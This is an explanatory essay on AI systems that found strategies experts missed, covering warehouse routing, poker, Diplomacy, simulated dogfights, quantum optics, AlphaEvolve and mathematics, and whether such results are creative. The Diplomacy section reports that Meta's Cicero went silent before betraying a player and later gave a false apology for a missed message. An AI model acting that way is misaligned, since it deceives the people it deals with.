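The network lost reward for the distance that robots still had to travel. It also took a large penalty for each robot whose next five moves were all waits, and another for each robot that the planner could not fit in. The reward therefore penalized jams but did not specify how to prevent them. Without the penalty for stalled robots, the trained system completed fewer tasks.

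The table gives the average number of tasks each robot completed in 800 time steps. In the "best of five" columns, the planner tried five orders each time and kept the most promising. The last column gives the best result among four established methods that use no learning.

| Map and number of robots | One random order | One learned order | Best of five random | Best of five learned | Strongest established method |
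|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style, 80 | 28.77 | 30.55 | 30.85 | 31.80 | 29.70 |
| Amazon-style, 100 | 22.49 | 25.59 | 25.92 | 28.84 | 26.60 |
| Amazon-style, 120 | 16.34 | 22.69 | 21.74 | 25.56 | 23.59 |
| Symbotic-style, 80 | 15.86 | 17.73 | 16.51 | 18.38 | 20.83 |
| Symbotic-style, 100 | 10.85 | 13.29 | 11.39 | 15.38 | 14.04 |
| Symbotic-style, 120 | 5.97 | 10.74 | 8.21 | 11.31 | 10.05 |

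Symbotic is a warehouse automation company, and the map modelled on its buildings has far more obstacles than the Amazon-style one.

A good order matters most on a crowded floor. On the Amazon-style map, one learned order beat one random order by 6% with 80 robots and by 39% with 120. Multiplying the per-robot results by the number of robots gives the total for the whole warehouse. Going from 80 to 120 robots raised that total from about 2,440 tasks to 2,720 under learned orders, but cut it from about 2,300 to 1,960 under random orders because the extra robots mostly got in the way.

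Trying several random orders can replace some of the learning, however. With 120 robots on the Amazon-style map, trying five random orders closed most of the gap with a single learned order, though it took nearly four times as long to compute. With 80 robots, five random orders did slightly better than the learned order. This approach also beat the strongest established method, so part of the system's lead comes from the planner the researchers designed rather than the network.

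The longest-trip-first rule was less competitive on the Amazon-style map, where it averaged 17.66 tasks per robot with 120 robots. On the Symbotic-style map with 100 robots, it averaged 14.01 tasks per robot, slightly more than a single learned ordering. The network outperformed the rule there only when the planner could choose among five of the network's orderings.

The established methods are a harder test than random orders. On the Amazon-style map, the learned system beat the best of them, WPPL, the winner of a 2023 robot routing competition, by 7 to 8%. On the Symbotic-style map with 80 robots, priority-based search won by a clear margin. It also looks for good priorities, but by search alone. With more robots it ran out of time, and at 120 it completed only 1.76 tasks per robot.

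A warehouse operator can also choose how many robots to run and how far ahead to plan. When Zheng and colleagues compared every method at its best settings, the learned system completed 3,364 tasks on the Amazon-style map, about 6% more than the next best method, their own planner with random orders (3,170). On the Symbotic-style map, it completed 1,740, about 4% more than the next best, priority-based search (1,666).

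The paper's average gain of 25% was over random orders, but MIT News describes it as a gain over "traditional algorithms as well as a random search method". It also quotes Zheng as saying that the approach can reach "super-human performance". Nobody steers 120 robots by hand, so "super-human" can only mean better than algorithms that people designed, and the lead over those was mostly below 10%. That could still be valuable, as Zheng says that an increase of 2 or 3 percent can have a huge impact in a very large warehouse.

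### What the network learned about traffic jams

To see what the network had learned, the researchers stopped a simulation of the Symbotic-style map at several points and sampled 100 priority lists at each. They reported no clear pattern early on, but once the floor became crowded, the network gave higher priority to robots inside the congested areas. In another run, the researchers assigned priorities at random until a jam had formed and then switched to the network. The jam began to clear about 15 planning rounds later, although they had not trained the network to clear jams that another method had caused.

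In that run, robots at the edge of the jam drove away from their destinations, which the researchers call "counterintuitive". They were blocking a narrow aisle that robots deeper in the jam had to use. They backed up to let those robots out, then continued on their way. The network steered robots away from the congestion even though this made some trips longer.

The network only ranked the robots, and it learned which ones to rank low and when. The reversing came from a planning method that dates from 1987. The planner keeps each robot off the paths of higher-ranked robots. If one of those paths runs through a robot's square, the planner moves that robot out of the way, backwards if necessary.

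The result also didn't contradict what experts believed. An older method called PIBT already changes the priorities of robots at every step to prevent deadlocks, and drivers use the same principle when they back up on a single-track road to let a lorry through. Unlike Move 37, which broke Go players' rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line, making room for other robots broke no rule among routing experts. The network was better at judging which robots should give way when there were too many for a person to follow, which is useful but less surprising than Move 37.

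The result also comes from simulated robots, which all move at the same moment, one square at a time, and carry out every instruction perfectly. A real robot needs time to brake and turn, and one that stops unexpectedly can invalidate the plans of the robots behind it. The researchers generated the tasks at random and halved the Amazon-style map to make it more crowded. The network can handle changes to the layout, but only if the map stays the same size.

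### Learned systems in working warehouses

Amazon reports using a learned model called DeepFleet in its warehouses, but the technical evidence so far concerns prediction. In *DeepFleet* (2025), a team at Amazon Robotics describes four models trained on movement records from hundreds of thousands of robots to predict what the robots will do next. The team tested the models on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors, having each model predict 60 seconds of traffic and comparing the prediction with what happened.

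The best model, which bases its predictions on each robot and its nearest neighbours, was off by 8.7 metres on average in the robots' positions. It was much better at estimating congestion, with an error of 3.4% in the share of time that robots lost to getting in each other's way. A model nine times its size, which treats the floor as an image with each robot as one pixel, had a position error of 25 metres, and its predicted robots jumped across the floor from one second to the next. The paper presents congestion forecasts and adaptive routing as possible later applications of the models.

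The company's public statements go further. When Amazon announced DeepFleet in 2025, it wrote that the model would improve its robots' travel time by 10%, but did not explain how it had measured this. Durham (2025), in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around likely congestion, making them 10% more efficient, but adds that "we still have a lot to figure out". If the figure is right, it is the more impressive result, because it applies to real robots. But people outside Amazon can't check it against a baseline, as they can with Zheng and colleagues' figures.

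Even a very accurate version of DeepFleet would not necessarily produce unexpected routes. Like AlphaGo's imitation network, a model trained to predict existing traffic is not rewarded for finding better routes. It learns the routing patterns of the software that now directs the robots, good or bad. AlphaGo needed a search and a value estimate to get beyond its training data, and DeepFleet would need something similar, such as a reward for throughput. Its developers mention reinforcement learning as one way to adapt the models.

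A newer deployment involves handling goods. Fortune's *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (2026) reports that Nomagic, which makes warehouse robots, is using a vision-language-action model for paying customers. This learned model turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Nomagic uses it for somewhat unusual situations that its robots often run into, and says it is among the first companies to run such a model in live production. Most people can already pick up an awkward package, so success here means catching up with them and gives little reason to expect strategies they have missed.

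Some researchers are deliberately looking for such strategies. *Searching for Freight's Move 37* (Caplice, 2026) argues that the freight industry mostly uses AI to do familiar tasks faster, and that reinforcement learning could find contracts or ways of matching loads to trucks that look wrong only because of current assumptions. Caplice is a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and chief scientist of DAT, a company that runs a freight exchange. He writes that every freight network has "its own Move 37 waiting to be discovered", but he offers this as a hope and reports no case from a working network.

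He does describe two theses from MIT. In one, reinforcement learning planned cargo ship routes and made good decisions within milliseconds, which is an improvement in speed. The other, a dissertation by Matthew Webb, is closer to what Caplice is looking for. Webb trained agents to disrupt logistics networks, and on irregular networks they ignored the main bottlenecks and concentrated on the area around a single target. According to Caplice, no human analyst had proposed this. But the strategy is for attacking a network, and it doesn't imply that there is an equally unusual way to run one.

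Freight also lacks an accurate simulator, one of the conditions that made Go suitable for machine discovery. Caplice imagines an agent that knows only the rules of the market and plays millions of simulated bidding contests against itself. But he also writes that shippers, carriers, regulations, weather and demand interact in ways that people only partly understand. Whoever builds the simulator has to guess how a carrier will respond to a contract that nobody has offered, and the more unusual the contract, the less past data they have to go on.

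## Which other narrow domains have produced strategies that experts missed?

Computers have found strategies that experts missed in poker, the board game Diplomacy, simulated air combat, quantum optics, data-centre scheduling and mathematics. People have since adopted or built on several of these strategies. The air combat tactic is harder to judge because it depended partly on what the simulator allowed.

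### Poker and Diplomacy

Professionals lost to the poker program Libratus in 2017 despite having an unusual advantage over it. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Noam Brown recalls that at the end of each day his team gave them a log of every hand the program had held. A poker player normally sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The log should have helped the professionals judge how often the program's very large bets were bluffs.

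A short calculation shows why such bets can work. Suppose the opponent holds a good hand that beats every bluff but loses to the program's strongest hands. With a pot of P and a bet of B, the opponent risks B to win P + B, so calling pays only if the chance of a bluff is greater than

B / (P + 2B)

The larger the bet, the more often a player can bluff before calling becomes profitable. When the pot is 100 dollars, bluffs can make up 33% of 100-dollar bets and almost 50% of 10,000-dollar bets. Brown says that overbets need "the right balance of hands", which the formula gives. Weak players who bet everything on poor hands bluff far more often than the formula allows, so they lose to anyone who calls.

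Even well-balanced overbets leave little room for error. A $10,000 bluff wins $100 if the opponent folds and loses $10,000 if the opponent calls with a better hand. On its own, the bluff makes money only if the opponent folds more than 99% of the time.

Diplodocus, a program that Meta AI presented in 2022, took risks that experts avoid in the game Diplomacy. Players control European powers before the First World War and reveal their troop movements at the same time. Diplodocus played Gunboat Diplomacy, a version in which players aren't allowed to talk and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

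Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped Meta develop Diplodocus, another Diplomacy program, described two of its strategies to Dharna and colleagues. People playing Germany usually rely on armies, but Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France leaving Germany's weak western border alone. Most French players did, because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could no longer build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

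Dharna and colleagues explain these choices by what the programs maximise. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward on average, whereas people often give extra weight to the worst outcome. The following example uses invented scores to show how the two can conflict. France attacks in 30% of games.

| German strategy | Score if France holds back | Score if France attacks | Average score |
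|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| All-in | 50 | 0 | 35 |

The all-in strategy scores higher on average, so it is the better choice over a long series of games, but its bad outcome is worse. If a tournament eliminated anyone who scored zero, an all-in player would have less than a 3% chance of surviving ten games, while a cautious player would always survive.

In this example, the all-in strategy has the better average as long as France attacks in fewer than half of games. If French players learn to recognise the plan, they can remove its advantage by attacking more often.

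Zijlstra's own play fits this explanation. He now fights harder for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia, which helped him match the program for a long time in one tournament. He suspects that experienced players, himself included, could raise their average by playing the full German opening, but he doesn't use it because he hates throwing away a game he might have done well in. This needn't be a mistake, since a player who values consistent results has a different objective from Diplodocus. The evidence is one expert's account of games he remembers, so it shows that such strategies exist but doesn't establish how much they are worth on average.

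Maximising expected reward can produce cautious play. AlphaGo earned the same reward for any win, so when it was ahead it gave up points to make winning more certain. Maximising reward leads to bold play when larger gains earn larger rewards, as in poker, or when a risky strategy has the best chance of success.

Cicero, the program that Zijlstra worked on, played the full game, in which players negotiate in words. Meta's researchers trained it not to send false plans and added a filter that blocked messages harmful to its own position. Neither rule mentioned silence, but together they led Cicero to send nothing to a player it was about to betray, because the honest messages failed the filter. If it still needed that player afterwards, it often apologised for not having seen a message in time. Zijlstra says this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero tried it on the same player more than once.

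### Air combat

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighter jets. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) write in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the contest was meant to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams took part, and a program by Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, won. The program then beat an Air Force F-16 instructor with the call sign "Banger" 5–0, as Breaking Defense reported in *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020).

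Heron's program immediately turned towards its opponent, flew straight at it while firing and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, called this plan "unimaginable for human pilots". The program scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost its own aircraft 16 times. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the attack. This kept him alive longer, but he never fired a shot.

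The simulator made the tactic easier than it would be in a real aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains that the program received perfect information about the state of both planes, while a real aircraft has to rely on its sensors. Neither side had a realistic gun, and a plane did damage by keeping its opponent inside an imaginary cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. Banger flew from a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so he didn't feel the forces of a tight turn, which would have made his task even harder.

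Such a cone is about 52 feet across at its far end, roughly the length of an F-16. Two jets flying toward each other, each at 450 miles per hour, cover the 3,000 feet between them in just over two seconds. A program given both jets' exact positions can correct its aim throughout that time, while a person can make only a few corrections.

Fortune (2020) lists accurate aim among the Heron program's strengths. If the tactic depended on that accuracy, pilots had not simply overlooked an option they had. Poker players could copy Libratus's overbets, but a pilot who copied Heron's attack in the air would lack the program's aim and risk a collision that could kill both pilots. In simulation, a misjudged pass only loses a round.

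DARPA's acting deputy director said in a speech opening the competition that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use. But Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told reporters that the result came with many caveats and that "we pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

Javorsek's view is closer to what happened next. DARPA (2020) announced that the programme would move from simulation to real aircraft and would measure how much pilots trusted the software. The later tests used the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes a digital test environment, the VISTA aircraft for exploring new AI behaviour quickly, and uncrewed test flights for final validation. On 2 May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force flew in an F-16 piloted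 by AI. Johns Hopkins APL, which worked on the programme, says the team had been testing for that flight since April.

The flight tests gave the programme evidence that a 5–0 simulator score couldn't, because flying a real aircraft exposes errors in the model used to train the program. But carrying a passenger safely is different from winning a head-on gun fight, so the Secretary's flight isn't evidence that Heron's tactic would work outside the simulator.

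### Quantum optics

In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. He gave it a virtual toolbox of the lasers, crystals and other parts in his laboratory. The program combined parts at random, and a simulator calculated the quantum state that each arrangement would produce. Whenever an arrangement produced useful entanglement, the program added it to the toolbox as a new part for later designs.

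Krenn wanted more complex entanglement, which physicists measure in dimensions. If two photons can both be red or both be green, their entanglement has two dimensions, and if they can also both be blue, it has three. Krenn let the program use two crystals and enough resources to make two three-dimensional pairs. He assumed the best possible result was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with ten. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second did, and both possibilities existed together in a superposition. The program had also arranged the paths so that the photons seemed to have passed through both crystals. As a result, which crystal the photons came from became another property that could be entangled.

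Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days of discussion to understand the design. It relied on a technique from an experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about. The computer had therefore rediscovered the technique, but nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement before. Krenn says that he and his co-authors did not invent the theoretical idea in the resulting paper and "just analysed what the computer has shown to us."

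People then extended the program's idea. They counted the ways to combine photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240 for one, two, three and four sources. They looked up the series in an online encyclopedia of number sequences and found that mathematicians already knew it from graph theory, the study of points joined by lines. The same numbers count the ways to schedule a tournament in which each team plays every other team once, for two, four, six and eight teams, ignoring the order of the rounds. Physicists can now translate some questions about quantum experiments into graph theory and answer them there. Several groups have confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

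The program had no measure of which results were important. In a chapter of *The sounds of science* by Alexander, Allen and colleagues (2019), Krenn and Zeilinger write that people still set the question and decide whether an answer is surprising, because science has no simple score like the result of a Go game. Krenn noticed the ten-dimensional state because he had expected no more than nine dimensions. Someone without that expectation might have overlooked it among the program's other results.

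### Data-centre scheduling

AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that improves computer code, uses large language models to suggest changes and a separate program to test them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores any version of it.
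2. AlphaEvolve takes an earlier version from its database and puts it in a prompt for a language model, together with other versions and their scores.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising versions in the database, where they become material for later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, compares this loop to natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, explains that the database balances performance against variety in features such as program length and complexity. This gives the search more than one idea to develop.

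Like AlphaGo's imitation network, AlphaEvolve's language model suggests options based on what people have done before. AlphaGo estimated the value of its options, whereas AlphaEvolve runs each new program and measures the result. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of letting it build on earlier successes, the system did worse on both tasks they tested. Much of its strength therefore comes from repeated selection rather than a single clever suggestion.

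One of its first practical uses was in Google's data centres, where software called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processor cores are still free. Those cores are then "stranded", because no new job can use them without memory. AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing rule for ranking machines and found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

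Here c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the fraction of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 40 | 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

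Machine B has by far the most free cores, but the job would leave it with 36 cores and only 4 GB of memory, so most of those cores would probably go unused. The last two terms of the formula penalise this imbalance. They add up to 2 when c and m are equal and grow as the two move apart. The first two terms favour machines with more room, which is why C beats A.

Novikov and colleagues tested candidate rules in a simulator built from records of past workloads, then checked the winner on recent data that the search had not used. After introducing the rule everywhere, Google measured an average recovery of 0.7% of its computing resources. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in May that the rule had been in use for more than a year. These are the company's own figures, but they are stronger evidence than a simulated gain of the same size because they come from working data centres.

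Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network policy. They say AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can work out from the formula how the rule will treat an unusual job, as in the example above, but would have to test a neural network on that job to find out.

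The rule can also do only limited harm. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the rule only ranks those. A bad ranking would waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without enough memory. The planner limited the learned priorities for warehouse robots in a similar way.

Another of AlphaEvolve's results shows that a machine's discovery may not be unique. The system found unnecessary bits in a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that removing them was safe. But the design software that Google uses at a later stage independently caught the same improvement. The chip would have had it without AlphaEvolve, though finding it earlier was useful.

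### Mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the larger grids with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and also works for complex numbers.

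The saving grows because a computer can divide a large grid into blocks and apply the method again to each block. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, it applies the method at five levels and needs 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. Mathematicians already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but some can't be repeated on blocks and others work only in a special arithmetic with two numbers. Fewer multiplications may not make a computer faster, since additions and moving data also take time.

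Anyone can check such a method by multiplying out its formulas and comparing the result with the ordinary product. AlphaEvolve's evaluation function rounded the numbers in each candidate to the nearest whole or half number, so that an approximate method couldn't pass as exact.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems that involve finding an object with some extreme property. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the improvements are small. One problem is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In 11 dimensions the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. A computer can confirm that the new arrangement works by measuring the distances between the balls, but that doesn't prove that 594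 is impossible.

AlphaEvolve found the arrangements, but people had a large part in these results. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems behind the discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system.

Its predecessor, FunSearch, shows how readable code can help people improve a result. In 2023 DeepMind used it on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch wrote short programs that gave each point a priority, and another program used those priorities to build the set.

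The researchers noticed that one successful program treated certain positions as interchangeable, a pattern that would have been much harder to see in an equally correct list of points. They guessed that larger sets would have the same symmetry and restricted FunSearch to sets of that kind. This soon led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of the largest cap sets.

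By August 2026, AI was contributing to proofs as well as arrangements and algorithms. Dharna and colleagues write that AI-assisted work had settled long-standing conjectures by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open problems, and that AI had solved some important problems autonomously. For the AI-assisted results, a reader needs to know whether the machine found the main step or filled in details of a person's plan.

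How far to trust a new proof depends on how it was checked. Some models can write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof verifier can check them. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, a problem might ask for a positive number with some property, while the formal version accidentally allows zero. If zero has the property, the verifier will accept a one-line proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

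A proof in ordinary prose has no such automatic check, so mathematicians have to read it, which can take months. A model can produce new manuscripts much faster than people can read them, so the number of proofs it has written is a poor measure of how many problems it has solved. Proofs deserve the most confidence when a machine has verified them and experts have confirmed their statements. A prose proof that only its producer has examined is still an unconfirmed claim.

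### Which conditions did each case meet?

The table compares these cases using the four conditions that made Go suitable for machine discovery.

| Case | Goal fully stated | Accurate, cheap simulator | Results can be checked | Mistakes can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | Yes, money won | Yes, the rules | Yes, over many hands | Yes in training, but real bets cost money |
| Gunboat Diplomacy | Yes, the game's result | For the rules, but only partly for human players | Yes, over many games | Yes, by starting a new game |
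| Air combat | In the contest, but not in war | Cheap, but simplified | In simulation, then by flight tests | Only in simulation |
| Quantum optics | Yes, a type of entanglement | Yes | Yes, by calculation and experiment | Yes, at the cost of laboratory time |
| Data-centre scheduling | Mostly, less stranded capacity | Yes, built from past workloads | Yes, by measuring real machines | Yes, by restoring the old rule |
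| Mathematics | Yes, if the formal statement is right | None needed | Yes, by calculation or a proof verifier | Yes, by discarding a wrong answer |

Unlike in Go, people's responses in Diplomacy are hard to simulate, even though the rules are easy to simulate. Those responses also change once players have seen a strategy, which affects how long a discovery stays useful. Germany's naval strategy works well while French players consider it harmless, but it may do badly against players who have learned to attack it. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method doesn't have this weakness, because no opponent can respond to it.

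## Do these solutions count as creative?

A creative product is usually defined as one that is new and valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people call persons, processes and products creative, and that most definitions start from the product. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, adds that a creative idea must also be surprising. Move 37 meets this standard fairly well, and the learned warehouse routing less so. Critics mostly accept that the results were good, but they doubt that a program should be called creative when it reached them in this way.

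### Boden's distinctions

Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (for "historical") if nobody is known to have had it before. If a girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve, her idea is P-creative, even though Shakespeare had it first.

She also describes three ways of reaching a new idea:

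- **Combining** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.
- **Exploring** means finding something new within an established style of thinking, or "conceptual space". Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along.
- **Transforming** means changing a rule of the style, so that ideas become possible that were not possible before. In an essay for the philosophy site IAI, she gives the example of cubism, which dropped the rule that a portrait has a single viewpoint. Picasso could then paint a woman with two eyes on the same side of her face.

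Boden sees creativity as a matter of degree, so asking how creative an idea is, and in what way, is more useful than asking whether it is creative.

### Applying them to Move 37 and the warehouse

By the 37th move, most games of Go have reached a position that has never occurred before, so nearly any move is new in a trivial sense. For Move 37 to count as creative, the idea of pressing down on a stone from so high up has to be new. The reactions of Redmond and Fan Hui show that it was new to strong professionals. It's harder to say whether it was new to AlphaGo. Similar moves may have come up in self-play, in which case the program discovered the idea during training and only applied it in Seoul.

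The move's value is also less clear than its fame suggests. It was a good move, but KataGo rates several ordinary alternatives about as highly. It probably mattered most for showing players that an option they had dismissed was playable.

Whether AlphaGo explored a space or transformed one depends on which space is meant. The rules of Go always allowed Move 37, so AlphaGo was exploring the space defined by the rules. But Boden defines a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a social group knows and values, and professional Go players' way of thinking excluded the move. On this basis, the philosopher of science Marta Halina argues in *Insightful artificial intelligence* (2021) that AlphaGo transformed the conceptual space of Go.

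Her other examples support this better than Move 37 does. AlphaGo regularly broke off a joseki before its accepted end and played elsewhere. It also played repeatedly along the second line, known in a Go proverb as "the route to defeat". These habits recurred from game to game, so they challenged general rules.

However, the space that changed was the range of moves people would consider. According to Boden, the deepest creativity involves thinking something that one could not have thought before. AlphaGo could always have tried Move 37, because its network gave the move a low but nonzero probability, and the game did not change that probability. It therefore seems more accurate to say that AlphaGo explored, and that Go players transformed their own style after seeing what it found.

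The warehouse network only explored a space its designers had fixed, which consisted of the possible orders in which to rank the robots. Nobody told it to favour robots stuck inside a jam, so that idea was new to it, but drivers and older routing methods had long used the same principle. The idea's value is easy to measure in deliveries, at least in simulation. The surprise was mild, of the sort Boden describes when an unexpected idea turns out to fit a familiar style. If anyone in the project combined ideas, it was Zheng and colleagues, who joined a trained network to a planning method from 1987.

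### Small discoveries, new knowledge and insight

In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver defends the word "creative" by describing self-play as a long series of "micro discoveries". The program tries something, keeps it if it works, and builds on it, millions of times.

Small advantages can add up quickly. Suppose each version of a program beats the one before it in 55% of games. If these advantages accumulate as the Elo scale assumes, the 21st version will beat the first in about 98% of games.

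Silver's account fits AlphaGo Zero well, since its corner sequences appeared one after another during training. He recalls that it found all the joseki people play, but the published paper documented five. His account explains only part of Move 37. Accumulated self-play trained the value network to recognise a good position, but the search still had to try a move to which the imitation network gave a very low probability. The account shows only that many small steps can produce something new and valuable without a flash of insight. Evolution does this too, and people disagree about whether to call evolution creative.

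Researchers disagree about whether a trained model can produce new knowledge or only interpolate, meaning fill the gaps between its training examples. Dharna and colleagues make the broader claim that systems trained by reward can "invent new knowledge", because reward favours whatever works, even if no person has ever done it.

Their collection supports the claim that this can happen, but it can't show how often, because they chose the 26 anecdotes for being surprising. Some of the discoveries were also new only to the program. LOLA, a method that lets an agent take its opponent's learning into account, arrived at tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and retaliating only after a betrayal. Game theorists had known it for decades. Still, LOLA learned the strategy from reward, not by copying examples, so even a rediscovery counts against the view that trained systems only interpolate.

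Halina compares AlphaGo with animals. Psychologists who study insight look for two abilities:

1. The animal can simulate an action mentally before trying it.
2. It understands general properties of things, such as rigidity, and can use that understanding in new situations.

A classic experiment with people shows why the second ability matters. Participants get a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and have to fix the lit candle to a wall. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. Most people miss it because they see the box only as a container, a bias psychologists call functional fixedness.

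Halina concludes that AlphaGo has something like the first ability, because its tree search tests moves without playing them. She thinks it lacks the second because it cannot successfully play close variants of Go. Tibetan Go, for example, gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. A human can adapt to that rule after hearing it once, whereas AlphaGo's networks were trained only on the standard game. So in her view AlphaGo lacks the insight of an animal but is creative in another way.

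Her comparison may be too generous to AlphaGo on the first ability. Psychologists define insight as reaching a complete solution without trial and error, and they test animals on problems the animals haven't practised. In 2002 a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food. Researchers thought she might understand hooks, until later work showed that wild crows of her species also make hooked tools. If this natural behaviour weakens the case that Betty showed insight, AlphaGo's millions of practice games should weaken the case that it did too.

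Halina is more convincing about functional fixedness. A proverb about the second line helps players learn, but it also stops them from seeing other uses for the line. AlphaGo's imitation network had learned the same habits from human games, and the search overcame them.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of Luigi Menabrea's memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, and added notes of her own. In the notes she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing (1950) gave several replies:

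- People can't be certain that their own original work didn't simply grow from what their teachers taught them.
- Machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from their instructions. Philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences, which is false.
- A machine could learn. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments.

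Turing's reply that machines surprise him is weak on its own. He admits that many of his surprises came from careless calculation. He also mentions a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and defies anyone to predict its answers. Being unpredictable didn't make those answers valuable. Amazon's picking schedules are both unpredictable and valuable, but they come from a method whose designers knew why it would work.

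The reply about learning is much stronger and applies directly to AlphaGo. DeepMind's researchers knew how to order a program to learn Go, but not how to order it to play on the fifth line. An article in New Scientist pointed out that none of AlphaGo's programmers could come close to beating it.

Lovelace's sentence can mean that everything a program does follows from its instructions and data. That is true of AlphaGo, but it is also true of a pocket calculator, so it doesn't help to tell creative programs from others. The sentence can also mean that programmers must already know how to produce any solution their program finds, and AlphaGo is a counterexample to that.

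Lovelace also wrote that the engine had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". AI's recent proofs of open conjectures conflict with this claim if it is applied to today's computers. But she was describing a particular machine, and Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence that such a machine could learn.

### Does a large search leave no room for insight?

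Another objection is that AlphaGo simply tried so many moves that one of them was bound to be good. That would fairly describe a program for noughts and crosses. A computer can go through every order of filling the nine squares, since there are at most 362,880, and needs no judgement about which are promising.

Go has about 10^170 legal positions. A search that runs 100,000 simulations, each evaluating one new position, examines one position in every 10^165. A random sample that small would be useless. The size of the space is therefore little help in deciding whether the program had insight, which depends on how it chose the few positions it examined and how well it judged them.

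KataGo's network gives Move 37 a substantial probability before any search. This is also evidence against the objection, because if finding the move depended entirely on search, a program that did not search should not find it.

A critic could answer that the real search took place during training. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would finish 146,000, about a thirtieth as many. That much practice probably explains much of what the program found and people missed. But people don't usually think less of an idea because the person who had it practised a lot.

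The objection applies better to Mario Krenn's program for designing quantum experiments, which combined parts at random with little to guide it toward promising combinations. People who think creativity requires insight should rate this program below AlphaGo, but those who judge only the product might well rate it higher, because its result opened a new line of research in physics.

### Who set the goal and judged the result?

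Krenn and Zeilinger point out, in the collection by Alexander and colleagues, that people pose the question and judge the answer. This point can also be used to argue against calling AlphaGo creative.

In the candle experiment, the psychologist sets the goal, but the person who thinks of using the box gets the credit, so setting the goal can't be what matters most.

The point about judging is more serious. AlphaGo could estimate how good Move 37 was, but it could not mark it as a move people would want to study. This would be fairly easy to add in Go. AlphaGo already calculated the probability that a human would play a move and the estimated chance of winning after it, so a program could flag every move with a low first number and a high second one, including Move 37.

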